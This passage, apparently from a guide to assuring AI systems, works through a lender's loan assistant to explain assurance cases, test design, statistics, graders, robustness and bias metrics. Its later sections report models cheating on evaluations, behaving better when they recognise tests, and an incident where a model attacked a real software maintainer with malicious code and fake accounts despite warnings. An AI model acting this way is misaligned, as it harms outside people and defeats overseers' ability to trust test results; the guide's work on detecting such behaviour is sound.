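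The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. One of the seven people interviewed, an end-user, wanted to know how the model would affect people downstream but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some knowledge was lost when people left. Kim and colleagues conclude that when money is short, assurance may be most valuable early, before anyone has built much. The firm could have learned from a few interviews that nobody wanted its tagging tool.

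The six experts, who worked in finance, the car industry and a non-profit, mostly found the framework comprehensive and thought professionals could use it. One found it too high-level, and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The experts were reacting to a ten-minute presentation and had not used the framework. The researchers found them through their own professional contacts and referrals.

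These trials were a useful test of the interview guide but a much weaker test of the rest of the framework, because the researchers collected no data, performance results or documents from either system. As a result, the outcome grades, which make up half of the maturity matrix, went largely untested. Nobody from an affected community took part, and one housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The researchers also used the first trial to design the matrix, so that trial could hardly count as an independent test of the matrix.

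Some experts worried that assessors would judge the same system differently, but no second team repeated the grading. No one followed up to see whether the recommendations improved anything. Kim and colleagues say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years. PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work.

### What an outsider adds to the developer's own tests

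The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and not general performance or regulatory compliance, but the three functions are still useful for planning work at the lender.

*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work. The assessor might rerun the lender's test of the assistant, although the scores won't match exactly because the assistant varies its answers. The assessor can also review the method, to find faults that a rerun would repeat. For example, if staff copied the test questions from the product documents, the test shows that the assistant can find a sentence but reveals little about whether it can help a confused applicant. Finally, the assessor can check whether the results support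 the lender's conclusion. The Forum warns about developers who treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, or use favourable data and dismiss the rest.

*Robustness* testing uses methods the developer did not choose. An assessor might write new questions, or spend a day trying to trick the assistant into promising a loan or revealing another applicant's details. The results depend heavily on the assessor's skill, so a failed attack by a beginner is weak evidence of security.

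*Supplementation* means giving the developer expertise or extra staff. The lender might hire a linguist to write test questions the way applicants really type. This is probably worth the money, but if the lender controls the work, it is first-party assessment, even though the Forum calls it third-party.

A full assessment needs to confirm the lender's own test results and run new tests for robustness. An assessor who only confirms the lender's results will miss the same problems the lender missed. New tests alone aren't enough either, because the lender will keep using its own tests after the assessment ends, and the assessor needs to know whether they are any good.

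### The assurance case

The assessor must now show how the test scores, interview notes and documents support a conclusion. An *assurance case*, one of several assurance methods, is a written argument that does this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a *claim* is a statement that is true or false, *evidence* is material that establishes facts, and an *argument* is the reasoning that connects them. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety, but *Fair by design* (2024) applies the method to fairness.

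Safety cases have a long history outside AI. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", with each term defined. "Routine use", for instance, means following the user's guide to treat the listed conditions. The argument then addresses each known hazard, including infection and blood sugar that is too low or too high. The evidence can make the conclusion more or less probable, but never certain.

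The main weakness of an assurance case is that its writers usually want the claim to be true, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. According to *DesCert* (2022), the case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition sources apart.

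Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, accepted in 2020 that confirmation bias was a credible objection to them. They rejected another common criticism, that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development. Yet Feakins, Morgan and Habli have since found that safety cases for the most capable AI models largely concentrate on the decision to deploy. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash when tested. The lender's safety case should likewise include decisions about data and design as well as final test scores.

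One remedy for confirmation bias is to search deliberately for *defeaters*, or reasons the argument might fail. Hawkins recommends that the writers look for challenges after each layer of the argument and then get an independent review. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why the writers raised or dismissed each objection, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) holds that an unresolved objection leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported.

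### A short case for the lender's assistant

Suppose the lender makes this top claim: "Configuration 14 of the assistant gives correct answers to applicants who ask in English about our personal loans." *Configuration 14* is a recorded combination of language model, instructions, documents and filters. *Correct* means the answer agrees with the loan terms in force that day. The claim does not cover advice on whether to borrow.

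The argument is that an applicant could get a wrong answer in four ways. The documents could be wrong, the assistant could misreport them, it could answer a question they don't cover, or someone could change the system after the tests. The case has a sub-claim for each.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Objection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents match the loan terms | The assessor compares them line by line | Staff may forget to update a rate | Dismissed: the documents take rates directly from the price list |
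| The assistant reports the documents correctly | Test questions from real chats | The lender may have picked easy chats | Dismissed: the assessor drew the sample from the full logs |
| It refers other questions to staff | Test questions on topics missing from the documents | Nobody is on duty at weekends | Upheld: the lender adds a call-back form, and the assessor tests it |
| Nobody changes the configuration without new tests | The change log and the vendor's contract | The vendor can update the language model without notice | Upheld, with no solution yet |

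Under the strict rule, the last objection leaves the top claim unsupported, even if the assistant answered every test question correctly. Lee and colleagues cite updates outside the system owner's control as one reason traditional safety cases fit AI badly. The lender could negotiate for a fixed version of the model, or find a way to detect updates and repeat the tests. It could also limit the claim to the day of the test, but that would be of little use to people who apply later.

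The assessor should also challenge the argument itself. The list of four ways to get a wrong answer omits answers that are accurate but misleading. For example, the assistant could quote the correct monthly payment and fail to mention a large arrangement fee. That answer agrees with the loan terms, so it is correct by the lender's definition, but it still misleads the applicant. A good way to find such gaps is to ask a colleague to write the case that the assistant misinforms people.

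### When the assistant becomes an agent

Suppose the lender now lets the assistant submit applications, read applicants' emails and change the bank account that receives a loan. The main danger used to be a wrong answer, but as an agent, the assistant can send the money to the wrong person.

The scope therefore has to include every tool the agent can use and what it may do with each one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI in physical machines, recommends that the top claim name the tools, the tasks, the operating conditions and the structure of authority. For the lender, this means writing down which actions need a person's approval, who can stop the agent, and which actions staff can reverse. Staff can easily correct a misspelled name, for example, but may be unable to recover a loan paid into a fraudster's account.

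The assessor also has to test combinations of tools. If an agent can both read emails and update customers' account numbers, a fraudster might redirect someone else's loan by emailing "corrected" bank details, even though each tool is harmless enough on its own. Brundage and colleagues note that a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still enable harm when software links it to several tools over a long task.

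Assessing an agent also requires different evidence, because an agent can report to an applicant that it has cancelled an application when it hasn't. The assessor must therefore compare its messages with the lender's records. The tests should run on a copy of the system with invented customers, and include failures halfway through a task. For example, if the connection drops after the agent has approved a loan but before it has recorded the approval, the assessor needs to know whether the agent will pay the applicant twice.

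## How do assessors test whether a system works as claimed?

The assurance case for the lender's assistant relied on test questions taken from real chats. The results are good evidence only if the assessor chose the questions well, asked enough of them and marked the answers consistently. The back-test covers the default model, so most of the difficulties below concern the assistant.

### From a claim to a test

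The assessor starts by rewriting the claim as something people can count. "The assistant gives correct answers" could become "At most 2% of the assistant's answers about personal loans disagree with the loan terms in force that day." An assistant that replied "Please call us" to every question would meet this standard, so the assessor also counts how many of the questions that the loan documents cover get a real answer.

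The test questions should come from real use. The assessor can draw them at random from the chat logs, after someone removes names and account numbers. A random sample will include few of the questions where a mistake does the most harm, such as what happens when a borrower misses a payment. The assessor can add more questions of this kind but should report their results separately, because mixing them in would distort the overall error rate. The logs also leave out people who gave up before typing anything.

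The assessor writes down the pass mark and the reason for it before anyone sees the assistant's answers. The call centre's error rate is a sensible reference point. If its staff misstate the terms in 2% of calls, an assistant with the same error rate leaves applicants no worse off. The assessor should also decide in advance how to handle ambiguous questions, so that nobody can excuse a wrong answer later by calling the question ambiguous.

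The assessor then puts the questions to the recorded configuration and keeps every answer. Suppose 9 of 600 are wrong. The assessor reads all nine and finds that seven concern the early-repayment fee. For each of those seven, the search tool had found last year's leaflet, and the language model summarised it accurately. One change to the search tool would fix most of the errors, which nobody could have guessed from the 1.5% error rate alone. The assessor needs new questions to test the repair, because the lender's staff have now seen the original 600 and could adjust the assistant until it answers those particular questions correctly.

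### Does the test measure what it names?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the thing it is named for. The lender might report that 94% of applicants find the assistant helpful, because 94% of those who clicked a rating button chose the thumbs-up. But an applicant who was given the wrong interest rate in a friendly tone may also click the thumbs-up. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect both construct validity and *ecological validity*, the degree to which test conditions resemble real use.

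*External validation* means testing a model at a site that wasn't involved in building it, such as another hospital or bank. A model may have learned patterns specific to one site, and testing it there won't reveal them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

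Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. They took 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. To decide which patients had sepsis, they combined official surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the results were:

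| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The alerts missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. An alert also adds little if doctors have already begun treatment. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

The researchers also calculated the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 in Michigan.

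Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis and when, but hospitals wanted warnings about the cases doctors miss. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals and patients. This was a failure of construct validity, and a bigger test using the same definition would have had the same flaw.

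Epic responded that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But raising the threshold can't catch any of the missed cases or improve the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

The Michigan team changed both the hospital and the definition, so its result doesn't show how much of the drop came from each. Later work suggests that the hospital matters too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from outside tests of the first model ranging from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that another team found the model did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis,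 cancer or several conditions.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own figures, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the threshold score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis.

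These four systems were already using the new version when the researchers collected the data. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders, so some alerts may have been counted as correct because of the orders they prompted. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

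### How much can a sample prove?

The assistant's error rate of 1.5% is below the 2% pass mark, but another 600 questions would give a slightly different figure. The assessor therefore reports a *95% confidence interval*, using a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. The simplest formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed error rate and *n* is the number of answers. It gives 0.5% to 2.5%, but is unreliable when errors are few. The Wilson method is more reliable in such cases and gives 0.8% to 2.8%. Because both intervals include rates above 2%, the lender has neither failed nor shown that it meets the mark. At the same error rate, it would take about 3,000 questions to bring the top of the Wilson interval down to 2%.

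If the assistant makes no errors, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true error rate were known exactly. The assessor can use the *rule of three* instead. When the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a true rate of up to 3/*n* remains plausible. If an assistant makes no errors in 300 chat answers, its true error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 500 wrong answers a year if it answers 50,000 questions a year. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the assessor needs 3,000 answers without an error.

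These calculations treat each answer as independent of the others. Suppose the 600 questions came from 120 chats, five from each. An applicant whose first question confuses the assistant will probably confuse it again, so errors cluster within chats. The effective number of answers is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number of questions per chat and ρ measures how alike the results within a chat are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3, the 600 answers are equivalent to about 273 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 0.6% and 3.8%. Assessors can avoid this problem by taking only one question from each chat.

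The sepsis model shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The median patient in Michigan received 93 scores from the new version. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that 13% of flagged hospital visits involved sepsis, while 2% of flagged individual scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. Both figures are correct, but the second will matter more to a nurse who has to respond to every alert.

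Assessors need to run each question more than once because the assistant can answer it differently each time. If 3% of its answers are wrong, it may always fail on the same 3% of questions, which the lender can find and fix. Or it may fail on any question 3% of the time, which leaves no particular question to fix. One run can't distinguish these cases, but five runs of each question would help. Runs of the same question also form a cluster, so the assessor learns less from five runs of 300 questions than from 1,500 different questions. For an agent, the assessor should also report how often it succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. If it files an application correctly in 95% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of five correct attempts in a row is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

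Repeated runs cost money, so assessors need a rule for when to stop. *Updates on AISI's work* describes a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models. The tool keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Assessors who stop as soon as the score reaches the pass mark will pass too many systems.

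### Can another model mark the answers?

People can mark 600 answers in a few days, but not 5,000 after every update, so assessors often use a second language model as a grader and give it the loan terms and marking instructions. Before they rely on it, they have to compare its marks with those of human graders.

Two people first mark the same 400 answers, without seeing each other's marks or the grader's. If they often disagree, the instructions are probably unclear, and the assessor should rewrite them before blaming the grader. The two people then settle their differences. A random 400 answers might contain only half a dozen errors, so the assessor deliberately includes many suspect ones. Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

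| | Grader marks wrong | Grader marks correct |
|---|---|---|
| People mark wrong | 30 | 10 |
| People mark correct | 18 | 342 |

The grader agrees with people on 93% of the answers, but a grader that marked everything correct would have agreed on 90%. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which is 80.4% here, given how often each side marks an answer wrong. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The assessor should also report the two kinds of mistake separately. This grader missed 25% of the wrong answers and flagged 5% of the correct ones.

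Now suppose the grader flags 320 of 5,000 new answers, or 6.4%. If the true error rate is *p*, the grader should flag a share of 0.75*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), which equals 6.4% when *p* is 2%. So most of the flags are false alarms. But the 5% false-alarm rate came from only 360 answers and could be anywhere between about 3% and 7%. The assistant's true error rate could then be anything from zero to roughly 5%, a range too wide to show whether it meets a 2% pass mark.

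A better plan is for people to read all 320 flagged answers, plus a random sample of the other 4,680 to estimate how many errors the grader missed. The assessor can also test the grader for biases, for example by padding a wrong answer with confident detail and checking whether it gets a higher mark. If the grader changes, the assessor has to compare its marks with people's again.

### Robustness and security

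*Robustness* testing examines how a system behaves when conditions get worse. The assessor takes questions that the assistant answered correctly and changes them in ways that shouldn't matter, such as adding spelling mistakes or putting a long complaint before the question. The assessor also makes changes that should alter the answer, such as asking about a loan larger than the lender offers. The assessor can also switch off the document search and check whether the assistant tells applicants that it can't find the terms or invents some.

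In *security* testing, the tester acts as an attacker. For example, the tester might hide instructions for the assistant in an uploaded document, which is known as *prompt injection*. An average failure rate can be misleading because attackers repeat whatever works. If an attack succeeds once in 200 attempts, someone who tries it 500 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. The report should therefore describe the testers' skill, time and access, as well as what they found. It should also state the computing budget, because UK AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing power an AI agent may use changes the capability that a test measures.

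### What did testers do in Singapore's pilot?

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and released its findings that May. According to the foundation's report, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025), the pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places.

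Each application had to be live or on its way to going live, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. The testers examined the whole application, not only the language model inside it, and did not review company procedures. Twelve applications served internal users and five served external users, across ten industries including banking and healthcare. AI Verify Foundation counts 13 that looked up documents before answering, as the lender's assistant does. According to BioSpectrum Asia's *Singapore Unveils Insights from world's first technical testing*, the highlight of the event presenting the results was a demonstration with Changi General Hospital, which uses AI to help analyse colonoscopies.

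Deciding what to test was difficult. Most deployers were interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and harmful content. Testers mostly used questions specific to the application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated unusual cases. They rarely used ready-made benchmark questions, except to check for harmful content in applications open to outsiders. AI Verify Foundation concluded that nobody has the right test data ready, and that people and AI both have to help create it. The lender's chat logs are therefore a good start, but they won't supply enough hostile or unusual questions.

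Human review and model graders were the most popular ways to mark the results. The foundation considers model graders necessary because people alone can't keep up, but it wants people to calibrate them. It also advises testers to examine the steps between question and answer, which is how the lender's assessor traced the repayment-fee errors to the search tool. It says this is necessary for agents.

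The pilot collected practitioners' experience, which is good evidence of what testers do. Because it did not set out to compare methods, it is weak evidence of which ones work. The foundation also hoped to prepare for an assurance market, which gives it a reason to present outside testing favourably. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that some participants wanted standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result, which presumably they can't count on yet. The work continues as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

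### When the answers leak

*Test contamination* happens when test questions or answers get into the material that developers use to build a system. A high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a published set of questions about consumer loans may well be in the training data, and the lender has no way to check. Contamination can also happen at the lender, if the staff who write the assistant's instructions have access to the test.

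The assessor can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the assistant gets 97% of the published questions right but only 88% of the new ones, the 97% score is a poor guide to its performance with applicants. The assessor can also change the interest rate in a copy of the documents from 7.9% to 8.3%. If the assistant still answers 7.9%, it isn't using the documents. To prevent contamination, the assessor can keep the questions secret, retire them after use and write some about products launched after the language model's training ended.

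A system can cheat on a test even when the questions are secret. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. The lender's assessor therefore has to check what the agent did, not only whether it reported success.

### When a model recognises the test

A secret test can still mislead if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, both made by Anthropic, could distinguish test scenarios from real use when prompted. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for willingness to sabotage safety research could do the same. Two newer Anthropic models had not spontaneously attempted any sabotage, but the institute said it couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

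Removing the clues is hard. UK AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and took some countermeasures. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research timeline.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes the system's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post by the researcher peralice, describes giving Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% and 53% of runs. Peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the comparison used only one task and took a couple of days.

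Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found in August 2026 that changing the identity of the person asking can affect how models respond to the same tasks (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but leading models tended to answer people from AI labs more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the effect harder to spot.

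The most detailed evidence comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and switched off some safety filters to learn what the model could do. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

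During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the task in a simulation. To the model's summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Assessors therefore shouldn't accept a model's answers about how it would behave as evidence of how it actually behaves.

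The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The team also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models had not tried in the other runs.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason stated for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
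| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Two models scored zero, but neither result is fully reassuring. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of this kind than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

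A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might be more careful on the real internet. The study covers only cybersecurity tasks and relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their actions.

### What is a pass worth?

Every confidence interval above is valid only if the system treats test questions as it treats real ones. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean answers are evidence only about its behaviour in tests, and another 3,000 won't show how it behaves in real use. This problem weakens the evidence from failures less than the evidence from clean answers. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has stated that it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 made the same claim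 while attacking a real person.

The simplest remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. The lender's assessor can ask questions through the public website at ordinary hours and give invented customers realistic names. The assessor can also measure how much recognising a test changes the model's performance by running the same task with and without an announcement that it is a test. If the scores differ widely, the lender shouldn't rely on the better one. A small difference is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

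Some experts would rather watch real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that assessors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that having people evaluate random samples of real conversations doesn't help them anticipate new problems. Both have a point. The lender can test the agent on rare dangers before launch and afterwards compare its behaviour in those tests with a sample of its real work.

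Recognition is probably a minor worry for questions about interest rates, where the assistant has little to gain from a shortcut. It matters more for the agent, which has long tasks to finish and may find ways around the rules. The lender can rely less on the test result by having a person approve every change of bank account, however well the agent performed.

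## How is a system tested for bias?

To test for bias, the assessor splits the system's results by characteristics such as sex, race or age and compares the groups, because a good average can hide a group the system works badly for. Most of the arithmetic is easy, but choosing what to compare is harder because reasonable measures of fairness conflict and some need records the lender doesn't have.

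### Approval rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most favoured group.

Suppose the lender's default model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 180 of 400 in group B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so group B's impact ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Under the *four-fifths rule*, which comes from US federal guidelines on hiring, any ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. An assessor can apply the rule to loans, but should state that it was written for hiring.

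If group B had only 20 applicants and the model approved 9 of them, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the evidence would be much weaker. A model with a true approval rate of 60% for group B would approve nine or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time. With 400 applicants, the same rate would give an expected 240 approvals, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 9.8. The actual 180 is about six standard deviations below that, so chance isn't a plausible explanation.

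The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.67 to 0.85 in the large group and from 0.46 to 1.22 in the small one. Even with 400 applicants, the assessor can be confident only that the lender approves group B less often, not that the true ratio is below four-fifths.

The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the assessor counts. If a fraud filter clears 99% of group A and 96% of group B, the ratio of clearance rates is 0.97, which is close to parity, but the filter stops people in group B four times as often as people in group A.

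An impact ratio does not show why the gap exists. Group B may have lower incomes, or the lender's income records may be less accurate for that group. The model may also use a variable, such as postcode, that partly stands in for group membership. To tell these causes apart, the assessor has to check whether the model's predictions were right.

### Error rates and calibration

The lender can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject someone who would have repaid, which is a *false positive* because the model wrongly predicted a default. Or it can approve someone who then defaults, which is a *false negative*. The rates are:

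- false positive rate = rejected applicants who would have repaid ÷ all applicants who would have repaid
- false negative rate = approved applicants who default ÷ all applicants who would default

A model has *equal error rates* if both figures are the same in every group.

*Calibration by group* means that an estimate of risk is equally accurate whichever group it describes. If the model gives applicants a 5% risk of default, about 5% of those applicants in every group should default. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration is a property of the score and doesn't depend on any later decision, so moving the cut-off can't change it. In the back-test, the model was poorly calibrated for self-employed borrowers. It predicted that 10% would default, and 26% did.

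### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the lender's model estimates each applicant's risk at either 5% or 20%, and both estimates are exactly right in both groups. The lender rejects everyone above 12%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with 5% risk (approved) | 800, of whom 40 default | 400, of whom 20 default |
| Applicants with 20% risk (rejected) | 200, of whom 40 would default | 600, of whom 120 would default |
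| Share of all applicants who would default | 8% | 14% |
| False positive rate | 160 of 920, or 17% | 480 of 860, or 56% |
| False negative rate | 40 of 80, or 50% | 20 of 140, or 14% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, yet a group B applicant who would have repaid is three times as likely to be turned away as a similar applicant from group A. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of applicants who would default, differs between the groups.

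The lender could lower group B's false positive rate to 17% by approving 413 of the 600 high-risk applicants in that group. But then 73% of group B's defaulters would get loans, compared with 50% of group A's, so the false negative rates would be unequal. The lender would also be rejecting people in group A while approving people in group B with the same estimated risk. Deliberately treating people differently by group also raises legal problems.

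Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this is not a quirk of one set of numbers. They compared the average score of defaulters and of repayers in each group, rather than error rates at a cut-off. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its defaulters and *y* the average score of its repayers. If the model is calibrated, the average score of the whole group must equal *p*:

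*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the equation can hold for two different values of *p* only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. The model would then have to give every defaulter a risk of 100% and every repayer a risk of zero, which no lender's model does.

Chouldechova reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Let *v* be the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted. Then:

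false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − false negative rate)

In the table, *v* is 20% in both groups. With *v* equal and *p* different, the two error rates can't both match.

Somebody has to argue for a particular measure of bias. An investor who buys the loans cares most about calibration, because it determines whether the expected losses are right. An applicant who would have repaid cares about the false positive rate. An assessor of a lending system has good reason to report both, and to record before seeing the results which gap between groups would count as a failure and why.

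This conflict does not justify leaving the model alone. Suppose the lender adds records of rent payments, and the model can now divide group B's 600 high-risk applicants into 360 with a 5% risk and 240 with a 42.5% risk. Expected defaults still total 120, and the model is still calibrated. The lender now approves the 360 lower-risk applicants, and group B's false positive rate falls from 56% to 16%. The error rates still don't all match, but far fewer creditworthy people are rejected. An assessor who finds a large gap should ask whether the model has less useful information about one group.

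### Missing records

Calculating these measures requires knowing who belongs to which group. US rules generally stop lenders from asking personal loan applicants about their race, so assessors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose people with a certain surname are equally likely to belong to group A or group B, and a neighbourhood contains 0.1% of the country's group A and 0.4% of its group B. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an applicant with that surname and address belongs to group B are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The assessor counts the applicant as 0.8 of a person in group B and 0.2 in group A.

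This can work fairly well for totals, but if the model gives everyone in that neighbourhood lower scores, the estimate will attribute most of the effect to group B, including rejections of people in group A.

When some applicants haven't stated their group, the assessor can still show how much the missing data could change the result. Gerchick and colleagues do this by assuming that all of these applicants belong to one group, then calculating that group's selection rate if the system selected none of them and if it selected all of them. If a group has *n* known members, of whom the system selected *s*, and *u* applicants are of unknown group, the group's selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *u*) and (*s* + *u*)/(*n* + *u*). With 100 unknown applicants at the lender, group B's rate could be between 180/500 and 280/500. If group A's rate stays at 60%, the impact ratio is between 0.60 and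 0.93. These are extreme cases, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, but reporting only the ratio of 0.75 leaves out a lot of uncertainty.

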